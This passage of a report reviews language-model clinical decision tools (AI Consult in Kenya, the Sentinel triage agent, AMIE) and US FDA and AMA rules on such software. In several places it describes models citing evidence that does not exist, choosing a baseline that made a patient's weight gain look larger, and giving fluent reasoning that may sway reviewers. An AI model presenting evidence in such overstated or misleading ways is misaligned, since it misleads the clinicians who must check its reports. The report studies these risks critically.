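For the woman on the surgical ward, such a model could read the surgeon's account of the operation, compare the night's breathing rates with earlier ones, and write that her breathing has sped up over the past eight hours and that she had bowel surgery two days ago.

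A doctor can check a written reason more easily than a score alone, but a language model's text can be plausible without being true. The model may cite a reading that is not in the record, rate the same patient differently on different runs, or make a convincing case for a wrong conclusion.

Researchers have tested the three systems below in very different settings.

| System | What it does | Who decides | Where researchers tested it |
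|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult | Checks a clinician's notes and plans during a visit | The clinician | Real care in Kenya |
| Sentinel | Rates the urgency of readings that patients take at home | Staff who receive the alert | Past records |
| AMIE, physician-overseen version | Takes the patient's history and drafts an assessment | A doctor | Simulated consultations |

### AI Consult at Penda Health

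Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check its clinicians' work. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it.

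In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs whenever a clinician finishes typing in one of five parts of the record: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines. The software sends the model everything entered so far, with a summary of relevant guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

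| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell that she can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing |

Only a red alert interrupts the clinician, and she can still leave her plan unchanged. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

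Penda sets the alert threshold in words by putting examples of red, yellow and green cases in the model's instructions. For instance, missing vital signs trigger a red alert. An early version produced too many red alerts about incomplete histories, so Penda made the instructions more lenient. A hospital can change such a threshold in minutes, but it has to run the new version to find out how many alerts the new wording produces. With a numerical score, it could calculate that number in advance.

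### Error rates and unresolved red flags

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at 15 clinics. The study compared 20,589 visits to clinicians who had it with 18,990 visits to clinicians who did not. The model also ran silently for the second group, so the researchers could see which flags it would have raised. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, then rated the records of 5,666 visits.

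| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided, from March |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% (22–41%) | 11 |
| Tests | 14% | 10% (1–19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% (7–24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% (7–18%) | 14 |

These are relative reductions. They imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and in about half of visits with it.

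The tool did little to improve diagnosis and treatment in the first month because clinicians often did not see the red flags or did not act on them. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red flag, whether or not the clinician could see the flags. Penda then made the software faster, appointed colleagues as coaches, and showed clinicians how their rates of unresolved flags compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red flag fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% in the silent group.

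Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits with a red flag on the first check also fell, from 45% to 35%. They may have learned to avoid common mistakes, but they may also have learned to write notes that the model doesn't flag. By the end of the study, their notes had a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. The physicians on the panel saw only the notes, so a clinician who had always asked about allergies but now wrote down the answer would appear to be making fewer errors.

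The panel's ratings were also inconsistent. When two physicians judged whether the same visit contained an error, their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement is more likely to hide a benefit than to create one, so it undermines the result less than the change in the notes does. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used a design that depends less on notes. At two Nigerian clinics, on-site physicians examined and treated the same patients as the health workers, then assessed the workers' plans with and without language-model feedback.

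The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. AI Consult prevented one treatment error per 14 visits, which works out to about 48 extra minutes of clinician time per error, although it also prevented other kinds of error in those visits.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference could be due to chance, and Penda got answers from fewer than 40% of patients.

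Penda's safety reviews found no case in which the model's advice caused harm, but they found two deaths that red flags might have prevented. One was in the silent group, where the clinician could not see the flags. The other was an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen, for whom the model had recommended oxygen. This case was in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on screen, and the reviewers could not tell whether the clinician had seen them.

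### A randomised trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI Consult helped patients. The trial ran at all 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. AI Consult again used GPT-4o, in a May 2025 release. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed 9,347 of their patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research.

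The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% of those without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval included no effect (odds ratio 0.77, 0.55 to 1.08).

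The adjustment changes the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients with AI Consult and 9% of those without it. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a summary from a research centre involved in the trial, presents the result more favourably. Its title is based mainly on the ratings of experts who read 2,000 visit records and rated the diagnoses and treatment plans written with AI Consult higher. But clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the experts may partly have been rating the model's writing. The trial found no difference in whether clinicians prescribed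 antibiotics and malaria drugs correctly, or in how often they diagnosed high blood pressure and malnutrition.

The trial also did not include the coaching and peer comparisons that came before the larger improvements in the earlier study. It began four days after that study ended, at many of the same clinics, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool.

Large benefits for a few patients would hardly show up in a trial of this size. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Nairobi clinical officer heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer credits AI Consult and says she would otherwise have sent the child home.

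The trial's experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought 72% of these responses were unjustified. In one of the Boston studies of drug warnings, by contrast, reviewers agreed with nearly all of the doctors' overrides. Clinicians at Penda may therefore have been ignoring good advice, though the experts had also read the model's argument and may have been persuaded by it.

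Even good advice may leave much of the risk unresolved. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a study of such a tool in African primary care, found that risks in clinicians' first notes were fully resolved in only 8% of visits.

### Sentinel and home readings

Patients with heart failure or lung disease may measure their blood pressure, oxygen or weight at home every day, which gives a monitoring service far more readings than its staff can study. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) tested Sentinel, a language-model agent that sorts these readings by urgency. An agent is a model that can choose and use software tools. For each reading, Sentinel retrieves the patient's diagnoses, medicines, hospital visits and earlier readings, then decides whether to look for more, such as clinical notes or phone call records. It uses Anthropic's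 Claude Opus 4.6, and each reading takes about a minute and a half and costs $0.34.

Sentinel rates each reading as an emergency, urgent, "monitor" or "not an issue". An emergency calls for contact with the patient within an hour and an urgent reading within 24 hours, while a "monitor" reading needs review within 14 days. Kim and colleagues call Sentinel autonomous because it chooses which data to retrieve, but its ratings are still a form of escalation, since staff decide what to do about them.

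AnsibleHealth, the company that makes Sentinel, wrote and paid for the study. The researchers ran the agent on 500 past readings from 340 patients. Three clinicians from a panel of six rated each reading without seeing the agent's answer, and the majority rating was the reference standard. All six clinicians are also authors of the paper. The main analysis left out 33 readings that all three clinicians rated differently, which were probably among the hardest to judge.

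The table shows how well Sentinel and two simpler methods identified the 104 readings that the majority called urgent or an emergency. The personal baseline compares each reading with the patient's own previous 30 days.

| | Sentinel | Fixed limits | Personal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings marked urgent or emergency | 30.8% | 53.5% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity | 88.5% | 98.1% | 18.3% |
| Specificity | 85.7% | 59.2% | 93.9% |
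| Positive predictive value | 63.9% | 40.8% | 46.3% |
| False alerts | 52 | 148 | 22 |
| Missed cases | 12 | 2 | 85 |

The personal baseline did badly because it treated long-standing abnormal readings as normal. The choice between Sentinel and fixed limits is closer than it appears from the predictive values. Sentinel raised 96 fewer false alerts than fixed limits but missed 10 more cases, so it is the better choice only if catching one more case does not justify about 10 more false alerts. A service whose staff cannot answer 148 false alerts may have to accept the extra missed cases.

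Sentinel rated 22.5% of readings as more urgent than the majority did (over-triage) and 8.1% as less urgent. It correctly rated 23 of the 24 emergencies, but it also called another 33 readings emergencies. Those 33 ratings would burden staff in practice, because each one requires them to reach a patient within an hour.

Kim and colleagues also compared the agent with individual clinicians, judging each clinician against the other two who had rated the same reading. The clinicians identified 24 of 40 emergencies and the agent identified 39. They claim that the agent had higher sensitivity than every clinician for both emergencies and all urgent readings, but one nurse practitioner had higher sensitivity for all urgent readings (95%, compared with the agent's 91%). The clinicians worked from a prepared summary and spent a median of only 7 to 28 seconds on a reading. They might have been more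 careful with a patient they were responsible for.

These figures all compare one judgement with another. The study did not track patients' outcomes, so nobody knows whether the 12 people with "missed" readings became ill or whether the 52 false alerts were really false. Kim and colleagues hope that Sentinel can reproduce the results of TIM-HF2, a trial in which a monitoring centre with doctors on duty day and night reduced deaths among heart failure patients by 30%. But those doctors could also change patients' medicines, which better sorting of readings would not replace.

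### Invented evidence, unstable ratings and persuasive text

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) warn in *ClinGuard* that a language model may cite a guideline or a set of orders that does not exist, and that other software may then act on it. One Penda clinician mentioned "AI hallucination cases" in the survey after the 2025 study. Another said the model overlooked real evidence, raising red flags about injections even when she had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

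ClinGuard is a design for catching invented evidence. Every claim the model makes must point to a dated entry in the record, and a separate rule-based program sends back or blocks any claim that does not. Wu and colleagues have demonstrated it only on past hospital records. It should stop a model from citing an oxygen reading that nobody took, but the model could still cite real readings selectively.

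In one of Sentinel's published cases, the agent's choice of baseline made the evidence look stronger than it was. An 87-year-old woman who had just left hospital weighed 72.05 kg. Most of the clinicians saw no issue, but Sentinel rated the reading urgent and cited a gain of 11.6 to 13.1 pounds (5.3 to 5.9 kg) in about two days. It had measured the gain from the bottom of her usual range, which was 66.75 to 68.8 kg. Measured from the top, the gain was 3.3 to 3.9 kg. That is still worrying in a patient with swollen legs who takes drugs to remove fluid, and two physicians who reviewed the case agreed that it needed escalation.

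Those physicians had read the agent's full reasoning when they reviewed the 17 readings that Sentinel had rated at least two levels above the majority. After discussion, they concluded that none was plain over-triage. The original clinicians, who had not seen the reasoning, had rated nine of the 17 "not an issue". The agent may have found something the original clinicians missed, or its text may have persuaded the reviewers. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving some reviewers the record alone and others an equally fluent argument for the lower rating.

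A model can also give different severity ratings to the same evidence. Kim and colleagues ran Sentinel five times on each of 100 readings, and it gave the same rating all five times for 83 of them. It was least consistent about which readings were urgent. Kim and colleagues left the model's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at its default of 1.0, which may partly explain the variation. The Penda trial used 0.1. A lower temperature makes a model's output more repeatable, but the model can then repeat the same mistake. The clinicians were not very consistent either. When they rated 20 readings again, they matched their own earlier ratings between 55% and 95% of the time.

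A repeatable rating may still be uninformative. In Penda's 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment flag, compared with 54% for yellow and 34% for green. Red was therefore a useful warning, but a clinician who took green as approval would have been wrong about a third of the time. For tests, the error rate was about 30% for all three colours, so the flag was almost no help in identifying errors.

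Another approach is to calculate concern with fixed formulas instead of having the language model rate it. Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents*, using vital signs, mental state and urine output, and carry part of each hour's score into the next. A doctor can then see how long concern has been rising, and the same readings always give the same score. The researchers have tested this only on invented patients. The language model writes a note to match the action the formulas select, so if they select the wrong one, the doctor will get a fluent justification for it.

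### AMIE under a doctor's supervision

AMIE is a Google system that interviews patients by text. Google's *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a version that takes the history but must not give the patient a diagnosis or individual advice. It passes a summary, possible diagnoses and a proposed plan to a primary care doctor, who makes the decision and remains accountable for it. The doctor doesn't have to be present for the interview and can make the decision later.

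Google tested this version of AMIE in 60 simulated cases. One group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and another of primary care doctors took histories under the same restriction, and supervising doctors reviewed the results. Assessors rated AMIE's histories, summaries and proposed plans higher than those of either group. The supervising doctors also made better final decisions when they worked from AMIE's material.

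Doctors reviewed AMIE's cases in less time than full text consultations took in an earlier study, but reviewing does not include talking to the patient. Google's researchers also acknowledge that the trial probably underestimates clinicians' ability, because they do not normally interview patients by text while withholding all advice.

AI Consult and Sentinel work from evidence that people or devices have already collected, whereas AMIE questions the patient and so also determines what evidence the doctor gets. If AMIE never asks a patient with indigestion whether the pain spreads to the arm, its summary may still look complete. The supervising doctor would have to think of the question and contact the patient again, which would use up some of the time saved.

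## Checking the evidence behind an alert: experiments and US device rules

A clinician who makes the final decision can protect the patient from a software error only if she notices it. Developers attach evidence to alerts partly to help her do that. Researchers have tested whether the evidence helps by showing clinicians deliberately faulty predictions, and Congress relied on the assumption that it does when it exempted some clinical software from medical device regulation.

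### Faulty predictions with and without explanations

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, each participant read online accounts of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they made separate judgements about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

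Two patients came with no AI prediction, which gave a baseline. Six came with predictions, some from a standard model and some from a systematically biased one. Another patient came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly chose 226 participants to see an explanation with each prediction, which was an X-ray showing the areas the model had relied on. When the model was biased, those areas were unrelated to the patient's illness.

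The table adds the reported changes in accuracy to the baseline of 73%.

| Prediction | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference of 2.2 points that was not statistically significant. Explanations raised accuracy by a similar amount (1.5 points) when the model was sound. If clinicians had been using explanations to spot bad predictions, they should have helped far more with the biased model.

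Most of the damage was to specificity, so participants diagnosed illnesses that the patients did not have, an error that a false alert can also encourage. The biased predictions also hurt participants' diagnoses more than the standard predictions helped them. If these averages held in practice, a tool that was sound for some patients and biased for others would have to be sound for about 67% of them to leave clinicians no worse off, even with explanations, and for about 80% without explanations.

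Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had thought the faulty explanations were obvious and was surprised that participants missed them. One possible reason is that a marked X-ray shows which area the software relied on but not why that area should matter. A doctor who sees a highlight in an odd place may assume the software has detected something she can't see. The researchers note that they recruited clinicians who make treatment decisions, and that others might understand such explanations better. A radiologist, for example, might be quicker to reject a highlight outside the lungs.

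The participants were younger than average and were answering a web survey. On a ward, they could have examined the patient, which might have exposed some of the errors, but they would also have had other patients waiting.

### Experiments where evidence helped, or didn't

Later evidence on image explanations is similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rated only eight studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with both the prediction and a map of the areas it was based on. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the map was added, though the second gain could be due to chance. Because the three conditions always came in the same order, practice may also explain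 part of the improvement.

Clinicians still tend to like these maps. In another of the eight studies, 97 clinicians rated them highly for clarity and trustworthiness. This is a concern because an explanation that raises trust whether or not the software is right will make its errors harder to catch. A third study compared three types of explanation among 118 people. They preferred and better understood counterfactuals, which show how an image would have to change for the software to give a different answer. But the participants were not experts, and people who understand an explanation may still not be able to use it to catch an error.

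Evidence seems to help more when the clinician can judge it for herself. In the German breast screening study, prompts that marked a suspicious area on a scan the radiologist had called normal led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The radiologist could look at the marked area and decide whether it resembled a tumour, even if she did not understand the software. At Penda Health, the language model's flags came with written reasons, and clinicians who had the model made fewer errors. Neither study separated the effect of the evidence from the effect of being told to look again.

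For the woman on the surgical ward, the reported rise in her breathing rate from 16 to 24 is this kind of evidence. A nurse can count the breaths again and find out at once if someone mistyped the number, but she cannot check a claim that breathing rate contributed 12 points to a risk score in the same way.

Checking that the readings behind an alert are correct may not show whether the alert is wrong. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a 2025 checklist for developers, warns that the factors that contribute most to correct predictions may overlap with those that contribute most to incorrect ones. For example, a false sepsis alert can cite the same fast breathing and raised temperature as a true one, so a nurse could confirm every reading and still have to examine the patient to find the cause.

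Explanations may be more useful to the people who test a model before a hospital turns it on than to the doctors who use it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was one of its strong predictors. The association was real, but the model could give wrong predictions in a hospital where priests visited more or fewer patients. A doctor with one dying patient might not question "priest visit" on a list of reasons, but someone who reviews the model's main predictors across thousands of patients is much more likely to.

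Researchers can also test whether clinicians use an explanation at all by scrambling it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) reports such a test in 10 cases. The researchers gave doctors the software's insulin dose with a list of reasons, but shuffled the patient's features and their weights in that list without telling them. Ten cases are too few for a precise answer, but the method would suit deterioration alerts. A hospital could run simulated alerts, attach another patient's readings to some of them and count how many clinicians noticed.

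### The four criteria for exemption

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on which software is exempt. The FDA issued it on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. Software must meet four criteria to be exempt.

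| Criterion | What the software must do | Software that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoid analysing medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from sensors | A program that finds abnormal rhythms in an ECG |
| 2 | Display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline | A program that builds a 3D model from a CT scan |
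| 3 | Support or give recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing her judgement | An insulin calculator that patients use themselves |
| 4 | Let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it | A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram but hides which variables mattered |

Most of the image and heart-tracing software that hospitals use counts as a device under Criterion 1, however well its output is explained. The criterion is less clear for vital signs. The FDA (2026) uses "pattern" to mean repeated measurements of a signal. A continuous glucose monitor's readings are a pattern, but routine vital signs from separate visits to the patient generally are not. The agency acknowledges a continuum between the two. It treats hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern, but it is unclear whether the surgical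 patient's readings, taken every four hours, would count.

To meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, which patients it is meant for and what data it needs. They should describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, including which patients the data came from. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and any missing or unexpected values. The FDA also advises developers to put the most important information first, since a clinician cannot review a recommendation that is hard to find among pages of detail.

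When a decision is not urgent, whether software counts as a device can depend on whether it shows the clinician this evidence. In the mammogram example, the clinician has time to think and the software suggests options without choosing one. The FDA still calls it a device because the clinician cannot see which inputs it used, how independent the test data were or what drove the recommendation. The example implies that a developer who disclosed all of this could avoid device regulation.

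### Why an urgent alert does not qualify

The same disclosure would not exempt a sepsis alert. The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The agency bases its reasoning on automation bias, which can cause errors of commission, such as following bad advice, and errors of omission, such as failing to act because no alert appeared. It expects both to become more likely when people are in a hurry.

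The guidance gives dozens of examples, and several closely resemble systems that hospitals already use.

| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Detects sepsis or stroke from patient information and alerts a professional | Device |
| Looks for deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings and alerts a professional | Device |
| Predicts heart failure admissions from daily home readings | Device |
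| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Warns of a drug interaction, based on approved labelling or peer-reviewed sources | Exempt if it also meets Criterion 4 |

An alert about the woman on the surgical ward would probably still be a device even if it showed her readings, their trend, the missing tests and the software's error rate. Giving her doctor an hour to study the evidence might not change that. In the FDA's view, a sepsis alarm may also fail Criterion 3, because it gives a specific diagnosis or directive instead of supporting the doctor's own judgement.

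These rules apply whether or not the software uses machine learning. The Saudi sepsis alert used no learned model, but in the United States it would match the FDA's sepsis example as closely as TREWS does. Removing the interruption may not exempt a tool either. CONCERN shows a coloured icon and doesn't page anyone, but it predicts deterioration within 24 hours, and the FDA's two cardiovascular examples differ in how soon the event might happen. Sentinel, the agent that sorts patients' home readings by urgency, resembles the heart failure example.

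When an alert is classed as a medical device, the manufacturer can still sell it but must usually first give the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective. FDA reviewers can examine errors across thousands of patients, which a doctor with a single alert cannot do. If clinicians often fail to notice faulty predictions, an outside check of the software is more useful than another on-screen explanation.

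The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues supports the FDA's caution, but it also raises doubts about the exemption for non-urgent software. Biased predictions misled participants even though they were not treating a deteriorating patient, so lack of time is not the only reason clinicians miss errors. However, the experiment did not directly test Criterion 4, because participants saw a marked X-ray rather than the fuller account of data and testing that the FDA recommends.

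### Objections and uncleared products

A fair criticism of the guidance is that it never defines "time-critical". It contains examples but no cut-off in hours. The FDA treats a 24-hour cardiovascular prediction as time-critical, but not a 90-day estimate of complications after a lung transplant. A developer whose software predicts deterioration over three days has to guess. Companies may also have an incentive to describe a useful warning as background information rather than tell a nurse to act on it now.

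A related objection is that Congress did not mention urgency. The Act requires that software be intended to let a professional review the basis for its recommendations, and the FDA added its own view that review is unrealistic when time is short. According to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, Senator Bill Cassidy complained in 2024 that the previous, 2022 guidance departed unacceptably from the Act. The FDA's reading is sensible in practice, since a doctor with 30 seconds can make little use of a right to review evidence. But guidance is not binding law, and a company could challenge this interpretation.

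Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the FDA did not seek public comment on revisions that were more than minor. Medmarc says the revisions significantly relax the rules, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift towards deregulation. Covington seems closer to the truth on urgent alerts, since sepsis and deterioration alarms still count as devices.

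Hospital practice does not match the guidance. In 2024 the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore and cleared eCART, the deterioration score that Yale adopted. But Epic released its sepsis model without FDA clearance, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Software that detects sepsis and alerts someone is almost exactly the FDA's example of a device, though Epic could argue that its score merely informs clinicians. A hospital therefore cannot assume that an alert included with its electronic health record has passed federal review.

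Clearance does not show that patients live longer at hospitals that use the product, and a cleared score can still perform poorly at a hospital with different patients or a badly chosen threshold.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

Language models make the four criteria harder to apply, because the same model can summarise a record, suggest a diagnosis and prompt a nurse to call for help. In August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy.

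The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices suggests judging risk by what the software does and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The software's role can range from giving information, to urging a particular action, to acting under supervision or alone. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies seek clearance, reports some of the FDA's examples.

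| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

This fits escalation software better than a simple division between human and autonomous decisions. A message that the surgical patient's breathing has sped up and a message to call the surgeon immediately both leave the decision to a clinician, but the second carries more risk if it is wrong. The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not make it count as mere information.

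The paper also treats escalation as a skill to test for both under-escalation, which leaves a sick patient without help, and over-escalation, which sends people to emergency care unnecessarily. Innolitics reports that testers would measure how soon a model escalates as a case develops and whether it avoids giving false reassurance. A model that sent everyone to hospital would fail, even though it would miss no emergencies. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists weighing these two errors among the paper's difficult cases. The right balance depends on the setting, for the same reason that no single alert threshold suits every ward. Sentinel's tendency to over-escalate might suit a service with many nurses but overwhelm one with few.

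Other proposed tests concern the weaknesses of written evidence. Testers would run the same case repeatedly and rephrase it to see whether the answer changes. They would also treat false confidence as a safety failure and consider whether the software's wording encourages automation bias. The wording matters for models such as Sentinel because its fluent reasoning may have persuaded the physicians who reviewed its disputed ratings.

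The next step after these tests would be what the FDA calls clinical confirmation, which need not be a trial. A company might run the software on old records, or on current patients without showing staff the alerts, as researchers did with P-WIN in Philadelphia. This second method shows how many alerts staff would receive and how many would be right, but not whether staff would respond to them or notice the wrong ones.

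The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product's launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues strongly for this, saying that a study before launch tests one version of a model at one moment. The argument has some force when the company behind the underlying language model can change it without the device maker's involvement. But monitoring finds false alerts much more easily than missed cases. The FDA suggests, among other things, that clinicians review samples of real cases, but if misses are rare, a small sample may contain none.

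Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not settle which generative functions are devices or how much evidence each level of risk would require. The law firm thinks formal policy could take months or years, since the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI led to key guidance only several years later. Until then, individual clearances will set the pattern. Innolitics cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for conversation and a fixed protocol for the clinical part, under a clinician's supervision.

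### Authority that depends on evidence

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, published its own framework on 13 October 2026 for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". According to a legal summary co-written by Kallur, the framework has four questions for health care providers:

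- What clinical function does the AI perform, and for which patients?
- What shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails?
- What may it do, and under what oversight?
- Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes?

Providers should revisit the questions about evidence and authority as results come in. A hospital might first run a deterioration model silently, then let it page a nurse, and later let it call the response team directly if its alerts proved reliable. The hospital could withdraw that authority if performance fell. The framework is not binding, and Kallur's summary gives no accuracy threshold for each step.

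The idea of earned authority is in tension with a policy the AMA adopted at its annual meeting in June, which describes AI as an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. The October framework leaves more room for software to take over a task once there is evidence that it can do the task, as software already has in diabetic eye screening. The policy and the framework are compatible if physicians decide how much authority the software gets, but then someone has to judge the evidence for the whole system, which is a different job from reviewing one patient's alert.

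The AMA has since adopted a more specific policy on responsibility. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that on 9 November the AMA resolved to seek laws protecting physicians who decline to follow an AI recommendation. The AMA also wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. These changes would make it safer for a doctor to override an alert she has checked and believes is wrong, but would give less help to a doctor who follows a wrong alert. A sepsis alert with a positive predictive value of 20% is wrong four times in five even when it works as designed, so a doctor who gave a patient unnecessary treatment because of it might struggle to show that the product was defective.
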